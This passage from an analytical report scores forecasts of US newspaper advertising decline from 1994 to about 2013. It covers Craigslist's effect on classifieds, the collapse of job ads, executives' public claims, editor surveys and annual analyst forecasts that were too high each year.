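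Higher prices had hidden the losses in classified advertising, as they had in newspaper advertising as a whole. Classified rates rose nearly 8% a year in the first half of the 1990s, a pace that would raise them by almost half in five years, while general prices rose 3% a year. But classified revenue grew only from $11.5 billion in 1990 to about $13 billion by the time Marsella spoke. If advertisers really paid the higher rates, newspapers were selling roughly a fifth fewer classified ads than in 1990. The recession of 1990 and 1991 explains some of that drop, and some advertisers surely negotiated discounts. Even so, publishers had made up for a large loss of volume by charging more, which they could not do against a rival that charged nothing.

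Other insiders were calmer. In 1997 Tim Landon ran Classified Ventures, the online classified company that Times Mirror, Tribune and the Washington Post Company had set up together. He said that for the next three years "the Internet is not going to have much effect on the newspaper business", and that his company did not want to threaten print. His forecast was right. Classified revenue rose from about $16.8 billion in 1997 to $19.6 billion in 2000, contrary to predictions of trouble by then. But his conclusion that the company should not threaten print was less sound, because those three years would have been a good time to build a competing service. His owners had reason not to want one.

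In February 1998 the NAA published *Untangling the Web*, its main study of online classified advertising. According to InternetNews' *Newspaper Study Finds People Like, Ah, Newspaper Sites* (1998), the Response Analysis Corporation gathered the data in the first half of 1997 in Princeton, Chicago and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Craigslist was based. Consumers rated newspapers' classified sites higher than rival ones overall, and found them more informative, entertaining and interactive. InternetNews reported no estimate of how much revenue newspapers might lose. Because the study compared newspaper sites with other sites, it could not show what would happen to the price of an ad once advertisers had a free alternative.

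Insiders also thought, with some reason, that property ads were safer than other classifieds. The National Association of Realtors, the estate agents' trade body, had spent nearly two years and millions of dollars on a national listings service that was close to bankruptcy, and Outing suggested that newspapers might "breathe a collective sigh of relief". In October 1998 the NAA found that 19% of home buyers used online sources and 58% relied on newspaper advertising.

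Outside firms were more willing to forecast specific amounts and dates. Jupiter Communications, an internet research company, estimated that online services had 1% of the classified market in 1998 and would have 6.4% by 2003. It predicted that newspapers and other traditional sellers would lose $3.2 billion that year, or 13% of their classified revenue. These figures imply a market of about $25 billion, with an online share of $1.6 billion. Jupiter therefore expected online companies to earn only about half of what the older ones lost, with advertisers saving the rest. This was an insight because it meant that a newspaper could not replace its lost print income even if it dominated online classifieds.

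Carlson reported Jupiter's forecast along with the views of Michael Beebe, a publishing analyst at Goldman Sachs. Beebe expected print classifieds to erode, though he gave no figure, and thought newspapers might have to take business from their own print editions before others did. Forrester predicted that newspaper revenue would fall 18% over the five years to 2004, according to E-Commerce Times.

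### Job ads, then cars and homes

The results by category are NAA figures. The trade site HispanicAd published the preliminary ones for 2000, and MediaPost's *Newspaper Ad Spending Now Half What It Was In 2005* (2012) has the later ones. The 2011 figure for other ads is the total minus the three main categories.

| Type of classified ad | 2000 | Later years | 2011 | Change, 2000 to 2011 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
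| Jobs | $8.7bn | $5.1bn in 2005 | $743m | −91% |
| Cars | $5.0bn | $5.2bn in 2003 | $1.1bn | −78% |
| Property | $3.2bn | $5.2bn in 2006 | $885m | −72% |
| Other | $2.7bn | | about $2.3bn | about −15% |
| All classified | $19.6bn | $17.3bn in 2005 | $5.0bn | −74% |

Marsella had correctly named job ads, which fell first and furthest and account for $8 billion of the $14.6 billion that newspapers lost. The first declines came on the West Coast. Help-wanted advertising at the *Los Angeles Times* dropped 8% between the last quarter of 1997 and the last quarter of 1998, and at the *San Jose Mercury News* it dropped 15% in 1998, according to The Independent's *Warning* (1999). Nationally, job ads still grew 8.6% in 2000.

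Job ads then fell 41% in the five years to 2005, when total newspaper advertising was at its record. Property ads helped to hide the loss. They grew by $2 billion between 2000 and 2006, during the housing boom, and then fell 83% in five years. Car ads began to fall earlier, from $5.2 billion in 2003 to $4 billion in 2006, before the recession started. Total classified revenue fell 12% between 2000 and 2005, and someone who looked only at that figure might well have blamed the weak job market.

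Nobody in the 1990s seems to have predicted which category of classified advertising would survive. The "other" category was almost as large in 2009 as in 2000, even though it included furniture, pets and garage sales, which people also listed on Craigslist. Writing for Poynter (2010), the media analyst Rick Edmonds credited paid obituaries, which had become nearly universal since 2000, along with wedding announcements and legal notices. So the mix of ads in the category probably changed, even though the total barely did. Edmonds expected some job advertising to return in 2010 and 2011, once the economy recovered, but in 2011 it was still less than a tenth of its 2000 level.

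Newspapers lost job ads to several kinds of competitor at once. *In Boomtown, But Still Stuck On a Bubble* (Darlin, 2006), a *New York Times* article about the *Mercury News*, reports that Silicon Valley companies hired less after the technology crash and posted their openings free on their own websites and on Craigslist, or on national job boards such as Monster. Forecasters in the 1990s worried mostly about other companies that would sell advertising, but employers that listed vacancies on their own sites no longer needed to buy ads.

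### How much of it was Craigslist

Craigslist, broadband, Monster and a recession all affected newspapers within a few years of one another, so economists can't separate their effects using national revenue figures. Two teams instead used Craigslist's opening dates in different places to estimate its effect.

In *Technology Shocks in Multi-Sided Markets* (2010), Robert Seamans of New York University and Feng Zhu, then at the University of Southern California, applied a method called difference-in-differences to Craigslist's gradual expansion. Suppose that over three years ad rates fall 12% at papers in cities that have Craigslist and 5% at papers in cities that don't have it yet. Recession and the general spread of the internet affect both groups and can explain the 5%. The other 7 percentage points are an estimate of Craigslist's effect.

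The method's weakness is that Craigslist did not choose its cities at random. If it went first to places where newspapers were about to decline anyway, the method would attribute too much of the decline to Craigslist. To help address this, Seamans and Zhu added a second comparison in the 2011 version of their paper, between newspapers that had a manager for classified ads and newspapers that had none. They reasoned that the first group depended more on classified ads. A general decline in a city's newspapers should hurt both groups, while competition from Craigslist should hurt the first group more.

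The published version, *Responses to Entry in Multi-Sided Markets*, reports that newspapers that relied more on classified advertising cut their classified rates by more after Craigslist arrived. The damage also spread to parts of the business that Craigslist did not compete with. According to NYU Stern, Seamans's business school, subscription prices rose 3.3%, circulation fell 4.4% and display ad rates fell 3.1%. The affected newspapers also became less likely to put their content online, though the usual advice to newspapers at the time was to do more online.

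Losses in classified advertising spread to the rest of a newspaper's business because it sells to both readers and advertisers. While classified ads were profitable, it made sense to keep subscriptions cheap, because every extra reader made the ads worth more. When ad rates fell, each reader brought in less, so the paper raised its price. Some readers left, and the display ads then reached fewer people.

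Craigslist's direct effect on classified advertising through 2007 looks modest beside the national fall in job ads, which were bringing in $3.6 billion a year less by 2005 than in 2000. *The Nation*, in a passage reproduced in NYU Stern's *Professor Robert Seamans' research on the impact of Craigslist* (2016), cited the study for an estimate that about a thousand newspapers lost $5 billion to Craigslist between 2000 and 2007. That is less than a twentieth of the well over $100 billion that newspapers took in from classified ads in those eight years.

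In *The Impact of Online Competition on Local Newspapers*, Djourelova, Durante and Martin (2025) followed Craigslist's arrival county by county from 1995 to 2009. Like Seamans and Zhu, they compared newspapers that relied more or less heavily on classified ads. After Craigslist arrived, local papers employed fewer journalists and managers, and made disproportionate cuts among editors who covered politics. The papers then published less political news and lost readers, who did not replace them with news from the web or other media. The researchers also found that voting became more partisan in the affected places and that ideologically extreme candidates gained support.

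The *Mercury News* went through something similar on a larger scale. After its job advertising collapsed, it still had an operating margin of about 9% in 2006, the figure Marsella had given for a paper that lost a quarter of its classified ads. It reached that margin partly by cutting the newsroom from 404 people to 280. The NAA's calculation treated most of a newspaper's costs as fixed, which is reasonable for a year or two. Over five years a publisher can cut nearly anything, and may keep a respectable margin while producing much less journalism.

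### Direction, size and timing

| Forecast | Number and horizon | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marsella, NAA, 1996 | A quarter or half of classified could go, in about five years | Right direction and right category. Too early, and the eventual loss was larger |
| Landon, Classified Ventures, 1997 | Little effect for three years | Right for the three years |
| Evans and Wurster, 1997 and 2000 | No size or date | Right about the mechanism |
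| *Untangling the Web*, NAA, 1998 | No loss reported | Cannot be scored |
| Jupiter, 1999 | $3.2bn, or 13%, lost in 2003 | About right for 2003, then far too small |
| Forrester, for 2004 | Newspaper revenue down 18% | Right direction, about four years early |

Jupiter's forecast is hard to check because it measured losses against what traditional sellers would otherwise have earned, which nobody can observe. The NAA said in 2007 that classified revenue had grown by 4% to 5% in both 2004 and 2005, which puts the 2003 total at about $15.8 billion. That was $2.1 billion less than in 1998 and $3.8 billion less than in 2000, and Jupiter's forecast loss of $3.2 billion falls between those two declines. But part of the drop came from the collapse in hiring after 2000, which Jupiter had not predicted, so its accuracy was partly luck. The 18% drop Forrester forecast would have reduced newspaper advertising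 to around $38 billion, a level it reached in 2008.

The forecasters who warned of losses were right that classified revenue would fall, and insiders at the NAA were as accurate about this as the outside firms. Both were less accurate about the size of the losses. Marsella's worst case was a loss of half of classified revenue, but newspapers lost 74% of it between 2000 and 2011. His calculation also assumed no losses in retail and national advertising, whereas Seamans and Zhu found that losses in classified reduced the rates for display ads too. That effect was small in their data, but the deep recession and the later shift of display advertising to the web caused much larger losses in display revenue.

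Timing was the most damaging error. Five years after Marsella's speech, classified revenue was well above its 1996 level. Measured from the 2000 peak, it fell past both of his thresholds only between 2006 and 2009. An owner who sold a newspaper in 1996 because of his date would have missed some of the most profitable years in the industry's history, and those who waited to see whether he was right had plenty of encouragement to stop worrying.

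By 2007, the failure of earlier predictions had become an argument for staying calm. Charles Diederich, the NAA's director of marketing and advertising, said people had been forecasting the demise of print classifieds for more than a decade, according to MPR News' *Where are all the ad dollars going?* (2007). He conceded that the internet was taking money from newspapers. But classified advertising had fallen only 2% in 2006, after two years of growth. Property ads had risen for 12 years in a row, though by March 2007 they had already peaked.

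## What executives, editors and the trade press said, 1994 to 2010

Part of Diederich's job was to sell newspapers to advertisers, so his calm in 2007 is weak evidence of what he privately expected. Most public statements about the industry's future have this problem, because the speakers usually had something to sell, such as advertising, shares or conference tickets, or a department budget to justify. A statement is more useful as a forecast if it went against the speaker's interest and was specific enough to be proved wrong.

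### Executives in the 1990s

In January 1994, cable and phone companies were promising an "information superhighway" of interactive services, and newspaper companies were deciding how much to spend on it. David Easterly, president of Cox Newspapers, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Stop the Presses* that he could defend having held back until then, but "now is the time to establish some turf", because others would if newspapers didn't.

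Hunter George, a vice president of Thomson Newspapers, which owned 112 small US papers, saw "no compelling demand" for electronic delivery of what a newspaper provided. Gordon Medenica, who ran planning at the New York Times Company, said there was no consumer market for electronic services. Both were nearly right about demand at the time, since Mercury Center had signed up only about 5,000 AOL subscribers, but neither said how long demand would stay low.

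Tony Ridder of Knight Ridder told the Los Angeles Times he suspected that the advertising slump that began in 1991 was not just cyclical. He said the company had responded by looking for new ways to deliver its products rather than by cutting back. Newspaper advertising revenue then rose about 60% in the nine years to 2000, but much of the increase came from higher rates, so Ridder may have been right that the industry had a deeper problem.

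In May 1994 Arthur Ochs Sulzberger, chairman of the New York Times Company, told a research institute's anniversary dinner in Kansas City that "newspapers are here to stay". He thought that for a long time the information superhighway would resemble a road in India, "chaotic, crowded and swarming with cows". He argued that people bought newspapers for judgment, not for raw news, of which there was already too much. A retired Kansas City reporter published the transcript in *“Punch” Sulzberger speaks* (Fitzpatrick, 2010). It also shows Sulzberger hedging. His company had arranged to distribute its work through Dow Jones and AOL, and it had just bought the *Boston Globe*.

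At least one person lower down in the company was more worried. Shirky recalled that Gordy Thompson, who managed the paper's internet services, told him in 1993 that a business had a problem when a 14-year-old could blow it up in his spare time. A reader quoted the recollection beneath Fitzpatrick's transcript. Shirky published it 16 years after the conversation, so he may have remembered the remark as sharper than it was.

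In June 1996 John Curley, who ran Gannett and chaired the NAA, told an NAA conference in Las Vegas that "The state of our industry is good and improving". He was presenting a survey of 2,645 adults that Gannett had commissioned. The title of Gannett's press release, *Study Shows Daily Newspapers Are Preferred Primary Advertising Source* (1996), suggests it was aimed at advertisers. Respondents preferred newspapers to all other media in each of the 14 advertising categories surveyed, including used cars (71%) and groceries (68%). The survey did not cover job ads, which the NAA's Tony Marsella named that year as the most vulnerable category. Two weeks later the Southeast Missourian (1996), a local daily, repeated Curley's sentence in its business pages and called the industry "alive and well".

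By 1999 some executives were much gloomier in public, at least about classified advertising. *FEAR.COM* (Brown, 1999), an AJR feature about an online newspaper conference in Atlanta, quotes Martin Nisenholtz, who ran the *New York Times*'s electronic business, as saying "The classified ad stream is a goner in the coming years". Donald Graham had given "classifieds, classifieds, classifieds" as his three reasons for putting the *Washington Post* online. Nisenholtz was also arguing for his own department, since he went on to say that newspapers should take the internet seriously. Graham had no such motive, because most of his profit came from print.

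Newspaper companies told investors a more cheerful story about the web. John Morton, a consultant who analysed the companies and wrote a column for AJR, attended a meeting in New York where they presented their plans to Wall Street. In *Web Spawns Talk, But Newsprint Turns Profit*, Morton (1999) wrote that most companies described their internet strategies at length, although most expected only $15 million to $30 million of internet revenue that year, about as much as one newspaper selling 25,000 to 50,000 copies brought in. Investors were then paying high prices for almost anything connected with the internet. In 2006, when investors doubted that newspapers had a future, executives talked up print and its audience instead.

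### The trade press

Morton's columns record one insider's views over an unusually long period. Morton (1993), in *Papers Will Survive Newest Technology*, doubted that electronic news would find a mass market, because most people didn't urgently need instant information. He did expect phone and cable companies to go after classified and local retail advertising, and he urged newspapers to invest while they had the money. Morton (1994), in *Caught Between The Past And Future*, calculated that public companies' newspaper revenue had fallen about 15% in four years after inflation, and that growth in classified advertising had been hiding weakness in retail. He still ended with "My bet is on growth." Revenue did grow in dollar terms for the rest of the decade. He was also right that print would bring in most of the revenue for years, and possibly decades.

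Morton's main argument that newspapers would survive was historical. In *Exploring the Cyberspace Future*, Morton (1996) wrote that no new medium had ever eliminated an existing one. In *Protecting The Local Franchise Online*, Morton (1998) said this was his basic answer to the state press associations that kept asking him whether newspapers would survive. The history is roughly right, but an industry can survive and still lose four fifths of its advertising. He conceded that online competitors might take "a big bite" out of a newspaper's revenue if it wasn't alert.

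Morton was less consistent about classified advertising. In *Dancing With The Devil*, Morton (1997) warned that Microsoft's technology could threaten the core of classified and retail advertising, and compared anyone who disagreed to a buyer of the Brooklyn Bridge. Nineteen months later, in *A Looming Threat to Newspaper Advertising*, Morton (1999) said he had "never been especially worried" about losing classified. His new and better worry was that shops selling directly from their own websites might stop needing newspaper advertising at all. But he was reassured that some young relatives researched Beanie Babies online and bought them at the mall.

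Other trade writers took the web more seriously. Lasica (1996), in *Net gain*, AJR's November cover story, agreed with internet users that top-down journalism was obsolete, but thought they would still want reporters and editors. In February 1998 Colin Phillips, the publisher of *Editor & Publisher*, told his magazine's conference on interactive newspapers that a "storm surge of new competitors" had arrived within a year. Such alarm also helped to sell places at the conference. InternetNews' *Publisher* (1998) reported Phillips's estimate that the internet would reach general acceptance in around five years, which was about right.

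*Editor & Publisher* also helped to survey 395 newspapers in early 1996. According to Outing, who wrote the magazine's online column, daily papers saw phone companies as their main competitors in interactive services, narrowly ahead of other newspapers and internet services. Their top reason for going online was a "desire to participate in the future", and making money came third. Some 44% of the dailies said they had a website. The share of all dailies was probably lower, because papers interested in the web were more likely to answer, and Morton put the number at about 500 out of 1,500 more than a year later. Outing forecast that about 2,000 newspapers would be online by the end of 1996. The magazine's worldwide count was 1,520 in February 1997 and 2,544 a year later, so his forecast was several months early.

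Some of the scepticism was well argued. Eric Meyer, a journalism professor at the University of Illinois who had tracked online newspapers for nearly 20 years, told Brown that papers should make "only a small bet" on the web. The price of a banner ad had dropped from $35 to $50 per thousand viewings to about $5. Nearly every paper that charged readers had given up, and the sites that reported profits weren't paying their share of the reporters' salaries. Meyer was right that online news would not pay for itself, but the classified business was at risk however much a newspaper invested in the web.

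The consultant David Cole was ahead of his time when he proposed in *Presstime*, the NAA's magazine, in about 1998 that newspapers store everything they gathered and sell uses of it, such as mailing lists of new parents for retailers (Morton described the article in his column). Fourteen years later, researchers expected targeted advertising to grow more than any other part of the local online market. Yet only 40% of the papers that supplied data for Pew Research Center's *The Search for a New Business Model* (2012) called it a major part of their sales effort.

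Nobody seems to have counted how much trade coverage was alarmed and how much was reassuring. The closest substitute is Herndon's qualitative reading of industry and general publications for his history of 1980 to 2005. He found constant anxiety about the future, tempered by equally constant profits. That fits these examples, but it can't show what share of writers expected serious damage.

### Defending the business, 2006 to 2009

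In March 2006 Gary Pruitt, chief executive of McClatchy, agreed to buy Knight Ridder and then defended the industry in the *Wall Street Journal*. He wrote that, counting website visitors, more people wanted newspapers' products than before, and that this was "hardly the profile of a dying industry". Columbia Journalism Review's *Gary Pruitt Picks a Few Cherries* (2006) replied that online readers were worth much less to newspapers than print readers. That objection was right, but the article also called Pruitt's mention of competition from Google "simply silly".

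Pruitt needed to persuade shareholders, because McClatchy's share price had dropped after the deal. He told *Fortune* that McClatchy was the leading local internet company in all its markets (Leonard 2006, *Newsflash*). That may have been true compared with local television stations, but when the research firm Media Metrix counted every kind of site in 1999, it found only one newspaper, the *Washington Post*, in the top ten of its own local market. Web sales still made up only 6% of McClatchy's advertising revenue.

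At the NAA's annual meeting in April 2006, the outgoing chairman, Jay Smith of Cox, told publishers to "stop whining", though he admitted, "The world changed a lot, and we changed a little". The association had just begun a campaign to promote newspaper advertising, and a strategist from its agency urged publishers to get their swagger back. An advertising buyer at the meeting complained that he couldn't buy print and online space together and still had to deal with newspapers' advertising departments by fax (Associated Press, *US newspapers hope to turn industry malaise*, 2006). Later that month John Carroll, a former editor of the *Los Angeles Times*, told a convention of editors that Pruitt and another buyer of newspapers had given them "sunny" forecasts the day before, and he offered "antidotes" (Carroll, *Last Call at the ASNE Saloon*, 2006).

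In December John Kimball, the NAA's marketing chief, called newspapers "an extremely healthy business" in Time's *Quotes of the Day* (2006), and said that 85% of adults read a paper or visited its site every week. Alexia Quadrani, an analyst at Bear Stearns, explained in the same article why that number was little comfort. Reaching 1,000 people cost an advertiser $20 in a newspaper and $5 online. If a paper with 100,000 print readers lost 20,000 of them and gained 60,000 online, its audience would grow 40%, but the income from one advertisement shown to everyone would fall from $2,000 to $1,900. In April 2008 Pruitt, who was about to become the NAA's chairman, still called total audience "the best predictor of future success" in the Washington Examiner's *Newspapers should remain a mass medium*.

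| Date | Speaker and occasion | Claim | What would make it right | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jan 1994 | Easterly, press interview | Others will take electronic services if newspapers don't | Outside companies lead online | Right |
| Jan 1994 | Ridder, press interview | The slump is not just cyclical | Revenue fails to recover | Wrong in dollars |
| May 1994 | Sulzberger, dinner speech | Newspapers are here to stay | No date or size given | Too vague to score |
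| June 1996 | Curley, industry conference | Industry good and improving | Advertising and circulation both rise | Half right. Advertising rose 35% from 1995 to 2000, while circulation fell |
| Late 1998 | Nisenholtz, online debate | Classified is a goner | Most classified revenue goes | Right, with no date. 74% had gone by 2011 |
| March 2006 | Pruitt, newspaper article | A growing audience means the industry isn't dying | Revenue follows audience | Wrong. Advertising fell 44% from 2006 to 2009 |
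| Dec 2006 | Kimball, magazine interview | Extremely healthy, with a powerful print product in 30 years | Revenue holds up, and print is still popular in 2036 | Wrong on health. The second part is not yet due |

In 2009, as advertising fell 27%, the NAA's president, John Sturm, wrote a letter correcting seven "myths" about newspapers, and one publisher sent it to its employees. Techdirt's *Newspaper Association Insists That Only Newspapers Can Do Real Reporting* (2009) agreed with six of the corrections, including the claim that most newspapers made an operating profit, and blamed much of the industry's trouble on large loans. Sturm was probably right about operating profits, but a profit in 2009 was little help in predicting the next five years.

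### What editors told pollsters

The World Editors Forum, an international association of newspaper editors, and Reuters started a survey called the Newsroom Barometer in 2006. Between October and December, the polling firm Zogby surveyed 435 editors and senior news executives around the world online. *For the first Newsroom Barometer, nobody 'Killed the newspaper'* (Chainon, 2007) reports that when asked "Overall, how optimistic are you about your newspaper's future?", 24% said very optimistic and 61% somewhat optimistic. Even where circulation had fallen over the previous five years, 80% were optimistic.

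The second survey, in March 2008, had 704 respondents, and again 85% were optimistic. *Future of newsrooms is integrated, claims editors survey* reported that the share who were very optimistic rose to 31%. US newspaper advertising was then in its third year of decline. North American editors were gloomier than the worldwide total suggests. Only 30% of them expected the quality of journalism to improve over the next decade, against 45.5% in Western Europe, according to the Benton Institute's *US newspaper gloom overshadows industry survey*. The forum's director described one meeting of editors in Delaware as "like a funeral" and said editors outside the US couldn't understand the mood.

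The optimism question cannot be scored because it had no date and no definition of a good future. It was also about editors' own papers, and people may rate their own prospects above those of their industry. The question about the most common platform for news is easier to check. In 2006, 40% of editors expected it to be online in ten years and 35% expected print. By 2008 the split was 44% to 31%. In the US, the editors who chose online were right, and the one in ten who chose mobile devices in 2006 may have been closest.

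In the 2008 survey, 56% of editors also thought news would be free in the future, according to Newswatch's *Majority of editors see integrated newsrooms, free newspapers in the near future* (2008). Since 85% were optimistic, at least 41% must have held both views. They were presumably counting on advertising to pay for the news.

American editors were more worried by the time Pew asked them about their finances. Pew Research Center's *News Leaders and the Future* surveyed 353 newspaper and broadcast executives between December 2009 and January 2010. The response rate was 36% among members of the editors' society and 24% among broadcasters. Pew asked how long they thought their organisations could stay solvent without significant new money or partners. Among newspaper executives, 36% said five years or less, 18% said six to ten years and 43% said longer.

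These executives seem to have been too pessimistic about closures. According to Pew Research Center, about 1,350 English-language dailies remained in early 2012, down from roughly 1,400 five years earlier, and far fewer than a third of the dailies had closed by 2015. The comparison is rough, since Pew asked what would happen without new money, and an insolvent newspaper can keep publishing under new owners. Owners could also keep cutting staff, and 92% of the newspaper executives had reduced their news staff in the three years before the survey.

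Among newspaper executives, 51% thought journalism was heading in the right direction and 49% thought it was heading in the wrong one. Asked what their organisations should have done differently over the past decade, 36% said they should have invested more in new technology and 30% said they should have charged for content earlier.

### In private and in hindsight

Some executives were much blunter when they could speak anonymously. For its 2012 study, Pew Research Center interviewed people at 13 companies, which together owned 330 dailies. One of them said, "There's no doubt we're going out of business right now." He thought a gamble on change had perhaps a 90% chance of speeding up the decline and a 10% chance of finding a new business model, and said nobody was willing to take the risk. Few newspaper insiders gave probabilities, and these can't be tested since the company hadn't taken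 the gamble. We also can't compare the executives' remarks with what they said publicly, because we don't know who they are. The date may explain their frankness as much as the anonymity does, because the papers in the study were losing $7 of print advertising for every $1 they gained online.

Technology reporters later claimed to have had more foresight than their employers. The Shorenstein Center's *Tech Beat* draws on interviews with 20 of them in 2014. Many said it was clear by the mid-1990s that the news business would have to change fundamentally, but their bosses hadn't listened to their warnings. A minority admitted they hadn't seen it coming. One said he had embraced blogging without understanding that it would help destroy the industry that employed him.

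Their behaviour suggests less certainty. At a conference in October 1999, eight leading technology reporters from publications including the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and *Time* agreed to quit and start their own website. That evening a venture capitalist wrote them a multi-million-dollar offer on a napkin. By morning they had abandoned the plan, because most of them "realized they had incredibly great jobs". People who were sure that the business was doomed would probably have taken longer to decide, though staying was a reasonable choice in 1999 and those jobs did last a few more years.

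Morton is one of the few insiders who publicly reviewed his own forecast. In *A Daunting Look Back*, Morton (2010) conceded that the headline of his 1993 column now looked too optimistic, and that he had not foreseen the growth of the internet, Craigslist or Monster. He admitted that he usually tried to include enough caveats in his predictions to leave himself a way out. He called himself "prescient" about the schoolchildren of 1993, who had grown up to find screens as natural as their parents had found newspapers, although in 1993 he had written only that this was "possible".

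## Yearly and five-year advertising forecasts, 2000 to 2013

John Morton also made numerical forecasts, which are easier to check than speeches. His firm, Morton Research, predicted that newspaper advertising would grow 4.0% in 2001, the lowest of seven forecasts.

### Seven forecasts for 2001

In early 2001 James Conaghan, who ran business analysis at the NAA, drew up an outlook for the year that listed other forecasts alongside his own. MediaPost's *Slow, But Sure?* (2001) printed the list. VSS expected growth of 7.0%. The NAA and Miles Groves, an economist at a consultancy called The Barry Group, both said 5.1%. The research firm Economy.com said 4.7%, the bank UBS Warburg 4.5% and the advertising agency McCann-Erickson 4.4%. Revenue then fell by 9%.

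The seven forecasts averaged 5.0%, about 14 percentage points too high, although only 3 points separated the highest from the lowest. Their agreement was a poor guide to their accuracy because they were not fully independent. Conaghan had drawn on other forecasters' work, and nearly everyone expected the economy to keep growing.

The average forecast was also almost identical to the previous year's growth of 5.1%. Someone who simply repeated that figure would have done about as badly as the experts, and someone who forecast no change would have missed by 9 points instead of 14. None of the seven predicted a decline. Raff's historical series shows that declines had happened before, but the largest since 1950 was 6.0%, in 1991, so a forecaster who planned for a repeat of that recession would still have been too optimistic.

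Conaghan's outlook gave separate figures for each kind of advertising, which makes it possible to see where he went wrong. He expected classified to grow 5.3% to $20.7 billion, "driven primarily by recruitment ads". It fell 15.2% to $16.6 billion, according to MediaPost's *Newspaper Ad Spending Down* (2002). National advertising fell 8.5% when he had expected a rise of 10.4%, and retail fell 3.4% when he had expected a rise of 3.0%. Classified accounted for $4.1 billion of his total miss of $7.1 billion. Job ads alone dropped 35% that year, as MediaPost later reported, or about $3 billion, which is roughly 70% of everything newspapers lost in 2001. (The table printed with his forecast puts total revenue for 2000 at $48.4 billion. This looks like a misprint for $48.9 billion, since the three categories add up to the higher figure and his growth rate fits only that one.)

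Newspaper advertising was already falling before the attacks of 11 September, so they do not explain the miss. It was down 4.3% in the first quarter and 8.4% in the second, according to The Media Leader. MediaPost published the forecasts on 26 April, after the first quarter had ended. To reach 5.1% growth for the year, advertising would have had to grow by nearly 8% over the remaining nine months.

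### How analysts built a forecast

Most forecasters started with a forecast for the economy and used it to estimate newspaper advertising. Lauren Rich Fine, who followed newspaper companies for the brokerage Merrill Lynch, explained her steps more openly than most in *Outlook 2004*. Merrill's economists expected the US economy to grow 4% in 2004 after inflation, and Fine estimated that this would increase the number of classified ads by 5%. She also expected a larger share of them to be job ads, for which newspapers charged higher rates, and counted this as a 3% rise in price. Together, these increases meant growth of about 8% in classified revenue. Classified was then about 36% of newspaper advertising, so it would add nearly 3 points to total growth. She expected retail advertising to grow more slowly and forecast 4.5% growth for the industry.

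The weak point in this calculation is the step from 4% economic growth to 5% more ads. That ratio came from the years before employers could advertise online. Suppose the employers in a town fill 10,000 jobs a year and buy ten newspaper ads for every 100 jobs, at $500 each. The paper earns $500,000. An analyst who expects hiring to grow 10% will forecast $550,000. But if hiring grows 10% and employers move some ads online, buying only seven newspaper ads for every 100 jobs, the paper will earn $385,000. Its revenue will fall 23% even though the analyst was right about hiring.

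A forecast that assumes a fixed ratio of newspaper revenue to economic output can show a decline only in a recession. Some analysts lowered the ratio by hand, but they could not tell from past data how far to lower it until after employers had left newspapers.

Conaghan's forecast for 2003 had the same limit, although it was one of the few that gave a range. The Newspaper Association of America's *Newspaper Advertising Looks to Gain Momentum in 2003, Says NAA* gave a low of 3.2%, which assumed a weaker consumer economy and a flat market for job ads, and a high of 6.1%, which assumed a quick improvement in the job market. The two cases differed only in how well the economy would do, and neither allowed for employers who were hiring again but no longer buying newspaper ads.

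Another common approach was to project newspapers' share of all advertising. Fine noted in 2005 that this share had fallen from a peak of 36.7% in 1949 to 18% in 2004. On average it had shrunk by about 1.3% of its value each year. If total advertising grew 5% a year while the share kept shrinking at that rate, newspapers' advertising revenue would still grow 3.6% a year. Newspapers had lost share for half a century while their revenue rose nearly every year, so an analyst could expect the share to keep falling and still forecast rising revenue.

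### The scores from 2001 to 2008

The table compares forecasts made before each year began, or in its first weeks, with the result. Where a forecaster gave a range, the average uses its midpoint. Results are percentage changes in print advertising up to 2005, and in print and online advertising together from 2006, when forecasters were routinely including both. The results come from Raff's series for 2001, HispanicAd for 2002 and Pew Research Center's table of NAA figures after that. Errors are in percentage points, and a plus sign means the forecast was too high.

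| Year | Number of forecasts | Lowest to highest | Average | Result | Error of the average | Error of "no change" | Error of "same change as last year" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2001 | 7 | 4.0 to 7.0 | 5.0 | −8.9 | +13.9 | +8.9 | +14.1 |
| 2002 | 2 | −0.5 to about 1 | 0.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −8.4 |
| 2003 | 5 | 3.2 to 6.1 | 4.9 | 1.9 | +3.0 | −1.9 | −2.4 |
| 2004 | 2 | 4.1 to 4.5 | 4.3 | 3.9 | +0.4 | −3.9 | −2.0 |
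| 2005 | 4 | 3.3 to 5.7 | 4.4 | 1.5 | +2.9 | −1.5 | +2.4 |
| 2006 | 4 | 2.0 to 4.0 | 3.1 | −0.3 | +3.4 | +0.3 | +2.8 |
| 2007 | 5 | −0.6 to 2 | 0.2 | −7.9 | +8.1 | +7.9 | +7.6 |
| 2008 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −16.6 | +15.1 | +16.6 | +8.7 |

The average forecast was too high in all eight years, by a mean of 5.9 points, and in seven of those years the result was below the lowest forecast. Forecasting no change would have missed by 5.2 points on average and been more accurate than the experts in six of the eight years. Repeating the previous year's change would have missed by about 6 points. Without the three worst years, the average miss was 2.1 points for the experts and 1.6 for a forecast of no change.

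The sample is small in some years and includes only published forecasts, so it would miss a gloomier analyst whose clients kept the numbers private. But the errors are all in the same direction for eight years, across several authors, so missing forecasts are unlikely to explain the pattern.

The forecasters did best in 2002 and 2004. Late in 2001 Kevin Gruneich, an analyst at Bear Stearns, projected that advertising would fall 0.5% in 2002, which was exactly right. John Sturm of the NAA told a conference to expect "a slow crawl", with growth of just under 1%, according to The Media Leader's *US Newspapers To Show Modest 1% Growth In 2002, Says NAA*. Gruneich, whom *Institutional Investor* had ranked among the top analysts for 19 years running, then forecast growth of 5% to 6% for 2003 in *These are the Good Old Days*, but advertising grew 1.9%.

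Other forecasters made the same mistake about 2003. Merrill Lynch's forecast of 4.0%, reported in The Media Leader's *US Newspaper Revenue To Grow 4.0% In 2003, Says Merrill Lynch*, was among the lowest. Morgan Stanley expected 4.5%, Credit Suisse First Boston as much as 6% and Groves 5.69%, according to MediaPost's *Newspapers Chart Ad Growth in '03*. The average in the table leaves out the Credit Suisse figure because it was an upper limit. Groves warned that his classified forecast would be "way too aggressive" if businesses were slow to recover.

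Conaghan used the recovery from the 1990–91 recession as his model and thought conditions were improving a little faster this time. Newspaper advertising had grown 19% in the four years after 1991, but print advertising grew 7% in the four years after 2001. According to Pew Research Center's *State of the News Media 2005* (2005), publishers also expected advertising to come "roaring back", as it usually did early in a recovery.

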